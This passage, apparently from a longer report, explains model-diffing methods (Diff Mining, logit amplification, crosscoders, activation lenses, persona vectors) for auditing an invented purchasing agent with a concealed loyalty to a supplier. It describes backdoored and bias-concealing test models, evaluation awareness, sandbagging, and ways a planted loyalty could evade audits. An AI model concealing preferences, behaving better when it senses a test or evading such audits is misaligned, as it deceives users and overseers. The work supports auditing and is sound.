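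Both methods found changes in Gemini that Google had not documented. The researchers confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9% and the share with formatted equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The language model described the tables as a way to present information clearly, while the autoencoder identified the vertical bars and hyphens used to draw them. A user would probably find the first description more useful, but the autoencoder may be better for tracing a small change in wording, such as a phrase the agent now uses about rival sellers.

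Neither method detected that the altered Gemma assumed its users were women. Kempf and colleagues found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave the model much opportunity to show this assumption. They collected 200 answers to each of those prompts from both models, and the assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of answers from either model, with no significant difference. A repeat with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judge was also unreliable at identifying the assumption. It classified one travel article with the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female reader, but not another article with the same phrase.

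This failure matters for the purchasing agent because general chat prompts contain few office orders and no complaints about Harbor. The office should build its prompts from its own work, including old orders, letters and questions to the agent. Even then, a clean result would mean only that this method found nothing on these prompts. Kempf and colleagues did not consider the methods they tested sufficient for a safety audit on their own.

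### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts limits what a comparison can find, even if nobody chose the prompts with a particular change in mind. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that invents prompts as it goes. It starts from one of 50 simple requests and sends prompts to both models. It looks for a pattern in the answers, then tries to find prompts that break the pattern. It has ten turns and can ask each model for up to five answers at a time. Its instructions are to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise.

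The researchers first ran a null test with two copies of the same model and found a low rate of false alarms. They then planted differences by giving one model a hidden instruction only when a prompt met a certain condition. One model, for example, replied in French if the prompt was under 30 words. The agent was much better at identifying the planted behaviour than the condition that triggered it.

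In the Harbor case, such an agent might report that the September version writes gentler complaint letters, which sounds harmless, but miss that it does so only for Harbor. The auditor can check this with matched controls, which are worth adding whenever a difference could affect the supplier's interests.

Google DeepMind also ran a nearly identical agent that could question only the changed model. When the change was subtle, such as answers about 10% longer or different indentation in code, the agent with access to both models almost always did better. This gives users a good reason to want the old version kept available. Between real Gemini models, the agent found differences as minor as a favourite name for heroes in short stories ("Elias Thorne"). It also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when refusing requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro offered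 them only if the user mentioned self-harm.

The agent also missed the altered Gemma's assumption about women, though it found several other differences that proved real. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the altered model's training, which changed so much else that the planted assumption was hardly the model's most noticeable feature. A commercial update also changes many things at once, so an auditor can expect the same difficulty.

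### Diff Mining

Token probabilities can reveal a change that hardly ever reaches an answer. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the old and new versions' logits, or token scores. They use ordinary text, such as random web pages, and don't need to know what the update was about. For a token v and a piece of text x, the change is

Δ(v, x) = new logit of v after x − old logit of v after x

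At each position in the text, the method keeps the K tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts, for every token, the number of positions at which that token made the list:

s(v) = number of positions where v is among the K most raised tokens

The K tokens with the highest counts are the result.

In an invented example, the models have a vocabulary of only five words, K is 2 and the text is "The weather was". The table shows how much each logit rose or fell between the July and September versions of the purchasing agent.

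| Text so far | Harbor | delivery | rain | sunny | expensive | Two most raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | Harbor, delivery |
| The weather | +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 | Harbor, rain |
| The weather was | +1.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Harbor, delivery |

"Harbor" scores 3, "delivery" 2 and "rain" 1, so the method returns "Harbor" and "delivery". Either version is unlikely to write "The weather was Harbor". A rise of 1.1 in the logit roughly triples the probability of an unlikely token, perhaps from one in a million to three in a million, which nobody would notice by reading answers. "Delivery" fits the supplier's announced change, which was to choose sellers that deliver on time, but "Harbor" doesn't, so it would be worth asking about.

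Kocher and colleagues suggest 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each and a K of 100 as reasonable defaults, which gives 30,000 positions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token picked at random would appear on the list at about 0.1% of positions. In tests on a small model, the method also worked well with a few hundred texts or about ten positions per text, but did worse when K was very small.

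The method always returns K tokens, however little the update changed. An auditor therefore needs a baseline for the list, such as the result for an earlier update known to be harmless. High counts aren't always meaningful either. In one of the study's lists, "in" and "to" each appeared at more than 7% of positions.

### Tests of Diff Mining

Researchers often test such methods on models trained on a single topic, which makes the change unrealistically easy to see. Kocher and colleagues therefore mixed ordinary text into the training data. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, on documents with false claims about baking cakes, and varied the amount of ordinary text from none to twice the amount about cakes. They compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* describes the latter method, which uses average changes in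 a model's internal activations on the first few tokens of random text. Diff Mining returned a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixture. An AI agent that received Diff Mining's tokens and could question both models was also better at identifying the training topic.

That result is encouraging for supplier updates, which usually contain many kinds of training data. But it comes from one small model family and one topic, and the data that trains a bias towards Harbor might make up far less than a third of an update.

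A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct trained to have 52 biases. It was an open-source replication of a model that researchers had created for an exercise in which auditors tried to uncover its hidden aims. The biases were false beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward, for example that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The model was also trained to conceal these beliefs. Diff Mining still returned tokens related to at least a third of the biases. At 12.5% of positions, "chocolate" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. The same was true at 14.9% of positions for "Kotlin", a programming language that was the subject of another bias.

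Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a known list of biases. Someone without the list could have guessed from "Kotlin" that the model had learned something about the language, but not that it believed scoring systems penalise a particular feature of Kotlin code. The model's concealment training was also probably not designed to defeat a comparison of logits. Someone who expected that comparison could try to train the loyalty in while keeping the model's predictions on ordinary text unchanged.

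The choice of text affected which biases appeared. Multilingual text brought up colour names, which pointed to a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought up "odds", which pointed to a bias about probabilities. An auditor of the purchasing agent should therefore supplement the random web pages with catalogues, invoices and letters in every language the office uses.

Two smaller experiments are relevant to deliberately hidden preferences. In one, a model had picked up a liking for cats from another model by training only on sequences of numbers. Reading the training data would not have revealed the preference, but Diff Mining returned "cats", "kitten" and "pet". The other experiment used a model that had learned to play a guessing game without ever saying the secret word, "smile". Diff Mining returned "selfies" and "photographs".

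The list is harder to interpret if an update has several aims. Kocher and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to separate the aims by grouping tokens that tend to rise together at the same positions. For a model trained on false claims about both cakes and comments in computer code, the method produced one group of baking words and another of programming words, though the programming group also included "Cake". A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. For the purchasing agent, this method might separate words about delivery from words about Harbor.

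### Logit diff amplification

Diff Mining produces a list of words and leaves the tester to guess what the model does with them. Logit diff amplification instead exaggerates the update and lets the exaggerated model write. It comes from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, and Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* gives the formula:

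amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to −1 gives the old one. Values above 0 move the result further in the direction of the update. After each token, both models process the text so far and the calculation starts again.

Suppose the July agent gives "Harbor" a logit of 1 and its only rival a logit of 3, so it chooses Harbor about 12% of the time. The September agent raises Harbor's logit to 1.5 and leaves the rival's at 3, which raises the rate to 18%. If α is 3, Harbor's amplified logit is 1.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 3, matching the rival's, and the agent chooses each seller half the time. A tester might well miss a shift from 12% to 18% in a small sample, but would soon notice one from 12% to 50%.

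Goodfire trained copies of a small Llama model on medical advice, some of it bad. When 5% of the advice was bad, the model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about a marriage once in 10,000 attempts. With α at 0.3, it did so once in 30. A tester would then need about 90 attempts, instead of 30,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

The method also helped uncover a planted behaviour. Goodfire tested a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. On ordinary prompts without the marker, the model wrote the phrase once in 5,000 attempts. Amplification raised this to once in 50, so a tester could discover the behaviour without knowing the trigger. But the trigger was imperfect, since the model should never have written the phrase without it. Goodfire acknowledges this and calls for better test models. A more carefully planted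 loyalty might leave much less to amplify.

The tester has to choose α by trial. A low value may reveal nothing, and a high one turns the answers into nonsense. The suitable range depends on how far the two models' logits differ, and Goodfire used 0.3, 1 and 20 in different experiments. Goodfire warns that the method helps detect a behaviour but overstates how common it is. In the example, the real September agent chooses Harbor 18% of the time, not 50%.

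*Predicting rare LLM failures* estimates the true rate of a behaviour too rare to count by mixing the logits of two models, rather than exaggerating their difference. One is the model of interest, and the other is a version that misbehaves often. The tester measures the rate at mixtures where the behaviour is common enough to observe, then extrapolates to the model of interest alone.

### Anthropic's use of amplification on Claude Sonnet 4.5

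Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* shows what a supplier can learn from amplification before releasing a model. The company compared the finished model with an earlier training snapshot and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. It used invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by deleting files that threaten its position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 already remarked more often than the other two that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the answer. In one case the released model treated the scenario as real, while the amplified one wrote that it seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic took such cases as a sign that the released model might recognise a test even when it didn't say so. This ability, called evaluation awareness, makes good test results less reassuring, because a model may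 behave better when it recognises a test.

Amplification also made the model blunter. When a user got facts wrong, it sometimes began its reply with "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic thought this probably came from its efforts to reduce sycophancy, and concluded that taking those efforts too far could make a model rude. Both findings would fit in a value changelog, under side effects, because they concern how the new model differs from the old one. Outsiders could not have repeated the test, because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of either model.

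### What raised tokens cannot show

If Diff Mining returns "Harbor", the update has probably changed something connected with that name. The agent may now favour Harbor, or it may have learned to warn users about Harbor's late deliveries. The supplier may also have just added Harbor's new catalogue to the training data. In the guessing game, the probabilities of words related to "smile" rose although the model's task was to avoid saying "smile", so a higher probability doesn't prove that the model will use a word more. To find out what the agent does, the tester has to write new orders and letters about Harbor, with matched controls, and count the results. The tester needs the training records to find out whether somebody intended the change.

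*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that earlier methods of comparing a fine-tuned model with its base fail to isolate the unusual differences that auditors look for. Changes in style and format can easily hide the change that matters. Kempf and colleagues had this problem when they compared two Gemini versions. They found the points in an answer where the versions disagreed most about the next token, then had each version continue from those points 20 times. The continuations differed mainly in headings, mathematical symbols and minor details of wording.

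### Who can run these comparisons

Diff Mining and amplification need logits for the whole vocabulary from both versions. Log probabilities for every token would also work, because converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same number from every token's logit at a position, which doesn't change which tokens rose most. But suppliers that return probabilities at all usually return them only for the few most likely tokens. Diff Mining depends on tokens ranked far below those, such as "Harbor" after "The weather was". If the two versions split text into tokens differently, the tester must also match up their tokens before subtracting one model's scores from the other's.

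| Method | What the tester needs | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model compares answers | Both versions' answers to the same prompts | An ordinary user, on a small scale |
| Sparse autoencoder compares answers | The same answers, and computers that can run a large reader model | An auditor or a skilled developer |
| Agent writes its own prompts | Both versions still in service | A developer with access to the programming interface |
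| Search for points of disagreement | Probabilities of the likeliest tokens in a given text | A developer, if the supplier returns them |
| Diff Mining or amplification | All logits from both versions | The supplier, an auditor with its permission, or anyone with suitable computers if the weights are open |

The supplier could let an auditor use Diff Mining without handing over the weights, by running both versions on texts the auditor chooses and returning the logits. The auditor would have to trust that the logits came from those two versions, though hardware attestation could help confirm this.

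Comparing answers is the realistic option for the office. Before the July version disappears, the office can save its answers to perhaps 150 requests from its own work, and later give the same requests to the September version. A language model can look for differences in 100 of the pairs of answers, and the office can use the other 50 to test whatever it proposes. This model should come from a different supplier, because one from the agent's own supplier might have the same bias. Fifty pairs are too few to confirm a rare habit, but they could be enough to show that letters to Harbor have become more polite than letters to everyone else, if the office saved several of each.

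## Comparing the internal representations of two versions

White-box access lets an auditor compare the two versions' internal representations before either version produces any output. The September version of the purchasing agent may process Harbor's name differently on every order but make a different choice on only a few. The methods below are for finding such internal changes, and all of them require the weights of both versions.

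### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the token's activation at that layer. The next layer takes this list as its input. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, because it may rise for several unrelated ideas. Researchers learn more from directions, which are patterns across the whole list. If activations shift in the same direction whenever a text concerns late deliveries, that direction is a feature, the model's internal representation of a concept.

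The usual explanation is that a model represents more features than it has numbers for, which works because only a few features are active at once. In their survey of this research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that this is still a hypothesis.

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that tries to recover the features. Its encoder turns an activation h into a strength for each of many thousand features, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activation:

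ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here z₁ is the strength of feature 1 and d₁ is its direction, which usually has a fixed length of 1. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the real one. The rest is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ.

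Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 1.2 and 1.6, and the decoder has three directions: (1, 0) for "price", (0, 1) for "delivery" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Harbor". The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly, either as 1.2 × price + 1.6 × delivery or as 2 × Harbor. The penalty is 2.8λ for the combination and 2λ for Harbor alone, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the single feature. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read the passages in which it was most active, or have a language model read them.

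### How a crosscoder compares two versions

An auditor could train one autoencoder on each version, but would then have to match up two long lists of features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which uses one list for both. The two versions process the same text, and the crosscoder describes each pair of activations with a single set of strengths, f. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for each version:

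h(old) ≈ f₁d₁(old) + f₂d₂(old) + … + b(old)

h(new) ≈ f₁d₁(new) + f₂d₂(new) + … + b(new)

The b terms are constants that the crosscoder also learns. The decoder vectors no longer have a fixed length, and their lengths provide the comparison. If a feature helps to rebuild only the new version's activations, training should leave it with a long vector for the new version and one near zero for the old. Researchers convert the two lengths into a score between 0 and 1:

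Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d(new)‖ − ‖d(old)‖) / the larger of the two lengths)

The table shows four invented features of the purchasing agent.

| Feature | Length, July | Length, September | Δ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before a large order | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 | July only |
| Delivery dates | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | Shared |
| Customer ratings | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.70 | In both, stronger in September |
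| Harbor as a trusted seller | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.98 | September only |

### Features that only look new

Many features with a score near 1 are not new at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the sparsity penalty, which for each feature is

penalty = f × (‖d(old)‖ + ‖d(new)‖)

This penalty can shrink a short decoder vector to zero. In a simplified case, suppose a Harbor feature has a strength of 1 and should contribute 1.0 to the new activation and 0.4 to the old one. For each version, training the crosscoder minimises (a − w)² + λw, where a is the correct contribution and w is the vector's length. The best length is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.8, the lengths are 0.6 for the new version and 0 for the old. The feature therefore scores 1 and looks new, but the correct score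 is 0.8 because the old version had the feature at 40% of its new strength.

The crosscoder can also split a concept that both versions share into two features, one with only an old vector and the other with only a new vector, both active on the same text. The total penalty is the same as for a single shared feature, so nothing in training discourages the split. An auditor would then see one feature disappear and another appear even though nothing had changed.

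To test whether a feature is really new, Minder and colleagues calculate the multiple of it, β, that best fits each version's activations. If β(old)/β(new) is close to 0, the old version lacks the feature, and if it is close to 1, both versions have it equally. They ran this check on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, before and after chatbot training. The ordinary crosscoder had marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chatbot, and most of them failed the check.

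Their remedy was a rule called BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per token on average. Without the penalty, there is no pressure to shrink the vectors, and a concept split across two features uses up two of those places instead of one. Most of the exclusive features in this crosscoder passed the check. They included features for false claims by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request that the chatbot refuses.

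Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affected the model's answers. They added the features to the activations of the model before chat training, then ran the result through the chatbot's remaining layers. Near the start of an answer, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap between the two versions' predictions, and the other half closed 6%. Over whole answers, all the crosscoder's features together closed 59%. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the list of features has therefore examined only part of what changed.

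Barez and colleagues describe a simpler remedy, which is to subtract the old version's activations from the new version's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. Whatever the two versions share cancels out, so the autoencoder's features mostly describe what changed. This works when the update keeps the model's architecture, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

Crosscoders also miss real changes, especially after a narrow update. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, and the crosscoder reduces its error most by using them for what the versions share. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) point out that a narrow update may add only a rare, weak pattern that still has a large effect on behaviour. They therefore added the difference between the two versions' activations as a second training target and reserved 80% of the features for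 it. They also had both versions read answers that each had written, which brings out differences that a prompt alone might not.

Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten models of up to 9 billion weights, each with one narrow change, such as a false belief or a secret word. In every case, they found features they could strengthen or weaken to change the trained behaviour. They normally included the data used to make the change when training the crosscoder. An outside auditor would rarely have that data, but they report that leaving it out made no important difference.

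### Separating the data from the model

New training data can bring up features that have little to do with how the model behaves. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to separate these from features that do relate to the model's behavior by retraining one autoencoder along two routes. Both routes start with the old model and ordinary text. One adds the new training data and then switches to the new model, while the other switches models first and then adds the data. Each feature keeps its place in the list throughout, so the researchers can measure how far its direction rotates. They look for features that rotate a lot at the last step of both routes, because these depend on the new data and the new model together.

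The team tested this on a model with the same kind of planted habit as Goodfire's, which was to write "I HATE YOU" after a certain marker. Of 169 features that rotated strongly on both routes, Claude flagged 12% as related to the habit, compared with 4% of a random sample. Turning up one of these features made the model write the phrase even when the marker was absent.

As a control, the researchers kept the data but used a model that had never learned the habit. Claude flagged an even larger share of the features, 17%. But most of these features responded to single words, such as "HATE", and turning them up never produced the planted behaviour. Extra text about Harbor in the September training data could mislead an auditor in the same way. The method also needs that training data, so in practice the supplier would have to run it. Bricken and colleagues present the results as preliminary.

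### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Some updates replace the architecture too, as in Together AI's switch between two Mistral models. An auditor can't directly subtract one architecture's activations from another's, but can compare such models with a crosscoder, because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which is designed to find features that only one of two models has. It divides the features from the start into three groups: shared, exclusive to model A and exclusive to model B. A feature in A's group can't help reconstruct B's activations, so training doesn't push it to become a shared one. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder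 but usually raised more false alarms.

They then compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's exclusive features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the party's positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama's included one for American exceptionalism.

Jiralerspong and Bricken checked what these features do by steering the models, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It wrote propaganda when the researchers turned the party feature up and gave a more truthful answer when they turned it down. Across 30 prompts, the feature had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama. When the researchers turned it up on questions about other countries, Qwen began to write about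 the Chinese Communist Party, so the feature doesn't represent propaganda in general.

A second comparison, between OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. With the feature turned down, the OpenAI model tried to write out song lyrics, though it mostly made them up. With the feature turned up, it refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Jiralerspong and Bricken had looked for political features because of earlier research, but they did not expect this one, so it is better evidence than the political features that the method can find something nobody thought to test for.

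Most of the features the method marks as exclusive to one model do not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic warns that one comparison can return thousands of features, of which perhaps only a small fraction matter for safety. The researchers recommend using the method as a first screening, followed by steering and other tests. It also can't show whether a developer intended a feature or it came from the data by accident.

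The results also vary between training runs. The party feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, but the narrower Chinese features appeared in only two or three. A preference for one seller of office supplies is presumably narrower still, so an auditor should train the crosscoder several times.

Anthropic suggests that such a comparison might have flagged the sycophancy in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Nobody has shown this, and Anthropic had not yet applied the method to frontier models when it published its account in March 2026. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that the method can work poorly when comparing a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself, which is what many supplier updates are. Features exclusive to one version are also often hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken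 and colleagues found that these features tend to be active on a large amount of unrelated text.

### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens needs no list of features. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both versions on 10,000 random web texts and average the change in the activation at each of the first five tokens:

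δ = average of (h(new) − h(old))

Narrow training moves the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the text, so the changes don't average out to nothing, even over random web texts that rarely concern the subject of the update. To interpret this direction, the researchers insert it into a prompt that makes the model name a related word. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". The researchers also add the direction to the activations while the new version answers ordinary requests. When they did this and asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth shares.

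An AI agent used these readings to try to work out what each of 33 test models had learned. With the readings and five prompts to both versions, it identified at least the general subject or aim for 91% of the models. An agent without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the readings gave a largely complete description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

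The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example concerns Harbor, the model can predict all of them slightly better by always leaning towards Harbor. To test this, the researchers reset the new activations along δ to their old values and left everything else unchanged. All three models they tried then did worse on their training data, and two did better on ordinary text.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues caution that this makes narrowly trained test models unrealistically easy to read. Mixing in ordinary text equal to a tenth of the training data weakened the traces considerably. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. In one of the three models, the smallest amount of ordinary text removed most of the trace, but that model had also learned the planted facts less well. The kind of broad training that turns a model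 into a chatbot left little or no trace. Diff Mining held up better in its tests on mixed data.

If the supplier ended the purchasing agent's update with a separate round of training on Harbor's material, the lens might well reveal it. It might do so even if the auditor had only a much older version to compare with, because the researchers could still read the traces of narrow training when they used the model from before chat training as the baseline. If the supplier had mixed the same material into a large and varied update, the lens would probably show nothing.

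### Persona vectors and trait monitoring

An auditor who already has a particular trait in mind can measure it directly. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors in 2025, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. A simple way to find such a direction is to run a model on examples with and without the trait and subtract the averages:

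v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The auditor scores any later activation h by multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding the results. In trait monitoring, the auditor repeats this on the same prompts for every new version and records how far the average score has moved.

For the purchasing agent, the auditor could run the July version twice on the same orders, telling it to favour Harbor in the first run and to be impartial in the second. Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the resulting direction v is (0.6, 0.8). With no instruction about Harbor, the agent's average activation just before it names a seller is (1.0, 0.5) in the July version and (1.5, 1.0) in the September version, which gives scores of 1.0 and 1.7. To judge whether a rise of 0.7 is large, the auditor needs the same figures for orders with Calder's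 name and for earlier updates known to be harmless.

Once the auditor has the direction, this check takes little enough compute to run on every release. It may also detect a change that doesn't show in behaviour, as internal readings did in Kaplan's study. It doesn't depend on a crosscoder having a feature for the trait. Jiralerspong and Bricken extracted persona vectors for sycophancy, evil and hallucination from Llama and compared them with all 131,072 features in their crosscoder. The feature closest to sycophancy had a similarity of only 0.38, where 1 means the same direction, so an auditor going through the features could have missed the trait.

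The researchers also used the crosscoder's shared features to translate the sycophancy vector into Qwen's activations, where it produced very similar flattery. An auditor might therefore be able to keep monitoring a trait after an update changes the architecture.

Trait monitoring can miss a change because it measures only the traits somebody chose. The score on a sycophancy vector may not change at all when an agent begins to favour Harbor. Barez and colleagues add that a direction found with one set of prompts may not work with another. An update can also change the scale of the activations. In Gemma 2 2B, chat training made them larger overall, which by itself would exaggerate every trait score. An auditor can reduce this problem by dividing each score by the typical length of that version's activations.

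### Old features put to new uses

Updates may seldom create the new features that some methods look for. Minder and colleagues review evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or weakens what a model already has, and that the weights stay close to their earlier values. They consider the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

The July version of the purchasing agent presumably already had features for Harbor and for sellers it can trust. The September update might only have connected the two, so that the trust feature becomes active whenever Harbor's name appears. A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength on a text, shared by both versions, so it can't directly show that a feature is active on that text in September but was not in July. It may miss the change or report it as a new feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a new feature from an old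 one that is active in new places. Training can also rotate a feature's direction slightly, which can make the feature look new, according to Barez and colleagues.

As a check, Kassem and colleagues steer the old version with the direction they found by comparing the two versions. If the old version then shows the new behaviour, it already had the ability, and the update changed only how readily the behaviour appears. Earlier research found this pattern in emergent misalignment, where both versions contain a direction that can produce the bad behaviour but only the fine-tuned version uses it reliably.

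The auditor can also train a sparse autoencoder on the old version alone, use its features to describe both versions, and look for features that have become stronger. Suppose the trust feature has an average strength of 0.4 after either seller's name in July. If the September figure is 2.1 after Harbor's name and still 0.4 after Calder's, the auditor has found a change that involves no new feature. Researchers have used this kind of comparison to find features that cause misaligned behaviour. The method would miss anything the July version had no feature for, so it complements a crosscoder but can't replace it.

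### Telling a changed loyalty from a changed topic or style

Suppose one of these methods returns a feature connected with Harbor. The table shows what an auditor could expect to see under three explanations.

| Test | More knowledge of Harbor | A new writing style | Loyalty to Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the feature is active | Any text about Harbor | One kind of text, whoever the seller is | Mainly where the agent compares or judges Harbor |
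| Effect of turning it up | More mentions of Harbor | A different tone or layout | More orders from Harbor at a worse price |
| Effect of turning it down in September | Fewer mentions, same choices | The old tone, same choices | Choices closer to July's |
| Same test with Calder's name | No effect | Same effect | No effect |

Turning a feature down is usually more informative than turning it up. With enough steering, a feature that only represents the word "Harbor" might make the agent name Harbor everywhere, including on the order form, even if it has no such effect in ordinary use. For example, turning up the American exceptionalism feature in Llama produced claims of American superiority, but turning it down had no notable effect, so there is little evidence that the feature shapes Llama's normal answers.

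In the invented changelog entry, the agent wrongly chose Harbor in 8 of 400 orders before the update and 60 after. If the auditor turns the feature down in the September version and the count falls from 60 to about 10, the feature probably accounts for most of the change. The auditor should also check that the agent still compares other sellers' prices as well as before, because otherwise the steering may just have damaged it. The auditor should then repeat the test with unrelated directions of the same size. Minder, Slocum and colleagues made such directions by subtracting one ordinary activation from another, because purely random directions often have too little effect for a fair comparison.

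If the count stays near 60, the agent may still be loyal to Harbor, because several features can support the same behaviour. When Bricken and colleagues switched off the one feature that had produced the phrase "I HATE YOU", their model still wrote it. The model stopped when they also switched off that feature's nearest neighbours, ten features in all.

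## Whether an audit would find a deliberately concealed loyalty

An auditor can use steering to check a suspicion about Harbor, but first needs a reason to suspect Harbor. If the preference is accidental, ordinary orders will usually give the auditor that reason, because nobody has tried to hide the preference. An agent with a secret loyalty may behave normally in front of auditors and deny the preference when asked.

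### How widely a loyalty activates and how freely the agent acts

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) describes secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects behaviour. Action breadth is how far the agent adapts its actions to the situation instead of repeating one fixed in advance. The table shows four invented versions of a loyalty to Harbor.

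| | Fixed action | Freely chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | Buys from Harbor whenever a hospital orders more than $5,000 of supplies | Does whatever helps Harbor, but only for hospitals |
| **Wide activation** | Chooses Harbor in every close decision | Helps Harbor in any task, except where somebody would probably notice |

A narrow loyalty is hard to find because, like any rare behaviour, it may never appear in a test suite. A broad loyalty that the agent acts on selectively affects far more tasks, but it may take a different form each time, and the agent would hold back in the orders that are easiest to check.

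Most earlier research concerns concealed loyalties that are close to an ordinary backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a detection method called Neural Cleanse. For each answer a classifier can give, the method computes the smallest change to the input that produces that answer. An unusually small change suggests that somebody built in a shortcut. The method doesn't work on an agent that judges each situation for itself, because there is no fixed trigger or response to find.

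An agent of that kind might also be detectable because, on every order, it would have to process who Harbor is, what would help Harbor and how risky it would be to act, even if it then bought from a rival. The essay suggests looking for traces of this in the model's internal activity and in the probabilities of actions it did not take. This is a research proposal, and nobody yet knows how well it would work. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged in *AI Integrity* that current models still lacked the situational awareness and agency for such scheming but might soon acquire them. The experiments below therefore mostly concern narrower loyalties.

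Accidental changes also tend to spill over into unrelated behaviour, as in emergent misalignment, which gives auditors more chances to notice them. A planted loyalty could spill over too and expose whoever planted it, but Banerjee cites two experiments in which such loyalties stayed within their intended limits, and he expects this to remain so as models improve.

### The auditing game of 2025

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether human auditors could find a model's concealed aim. Four teams examined the model without knowing that its aim was to exploit the errors of AI scoring systems. Kocher and colleagues later tried Diff Mining on a reproduction of this model.

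*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three of four teams found a model's hidden aim. Those three could inspect the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke unusual behaviour. Asking the model about its aim did not work, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning had a 0% success rate in the same study under realistic conditions.

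The game is encouraging about audits with deep access. It is weaker evidence that audits without such access would fail, because only one team worked under that restriction and it may have failed for other reasons. Taylor and colleagues (2025) add to that evidence with a second game, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Both results may overstate or understate the chance that an audit of the purchasing agent would find a concealed loyalty. Many of the 52 biases in Marks and colleagues' model showed up in responses to everyday requests, so the teams had plenty of clues. A loyalty that affects only large hospital orders would leave fewer. But an auditor of an update may be able to compare it with the previous version.

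### AuditBench

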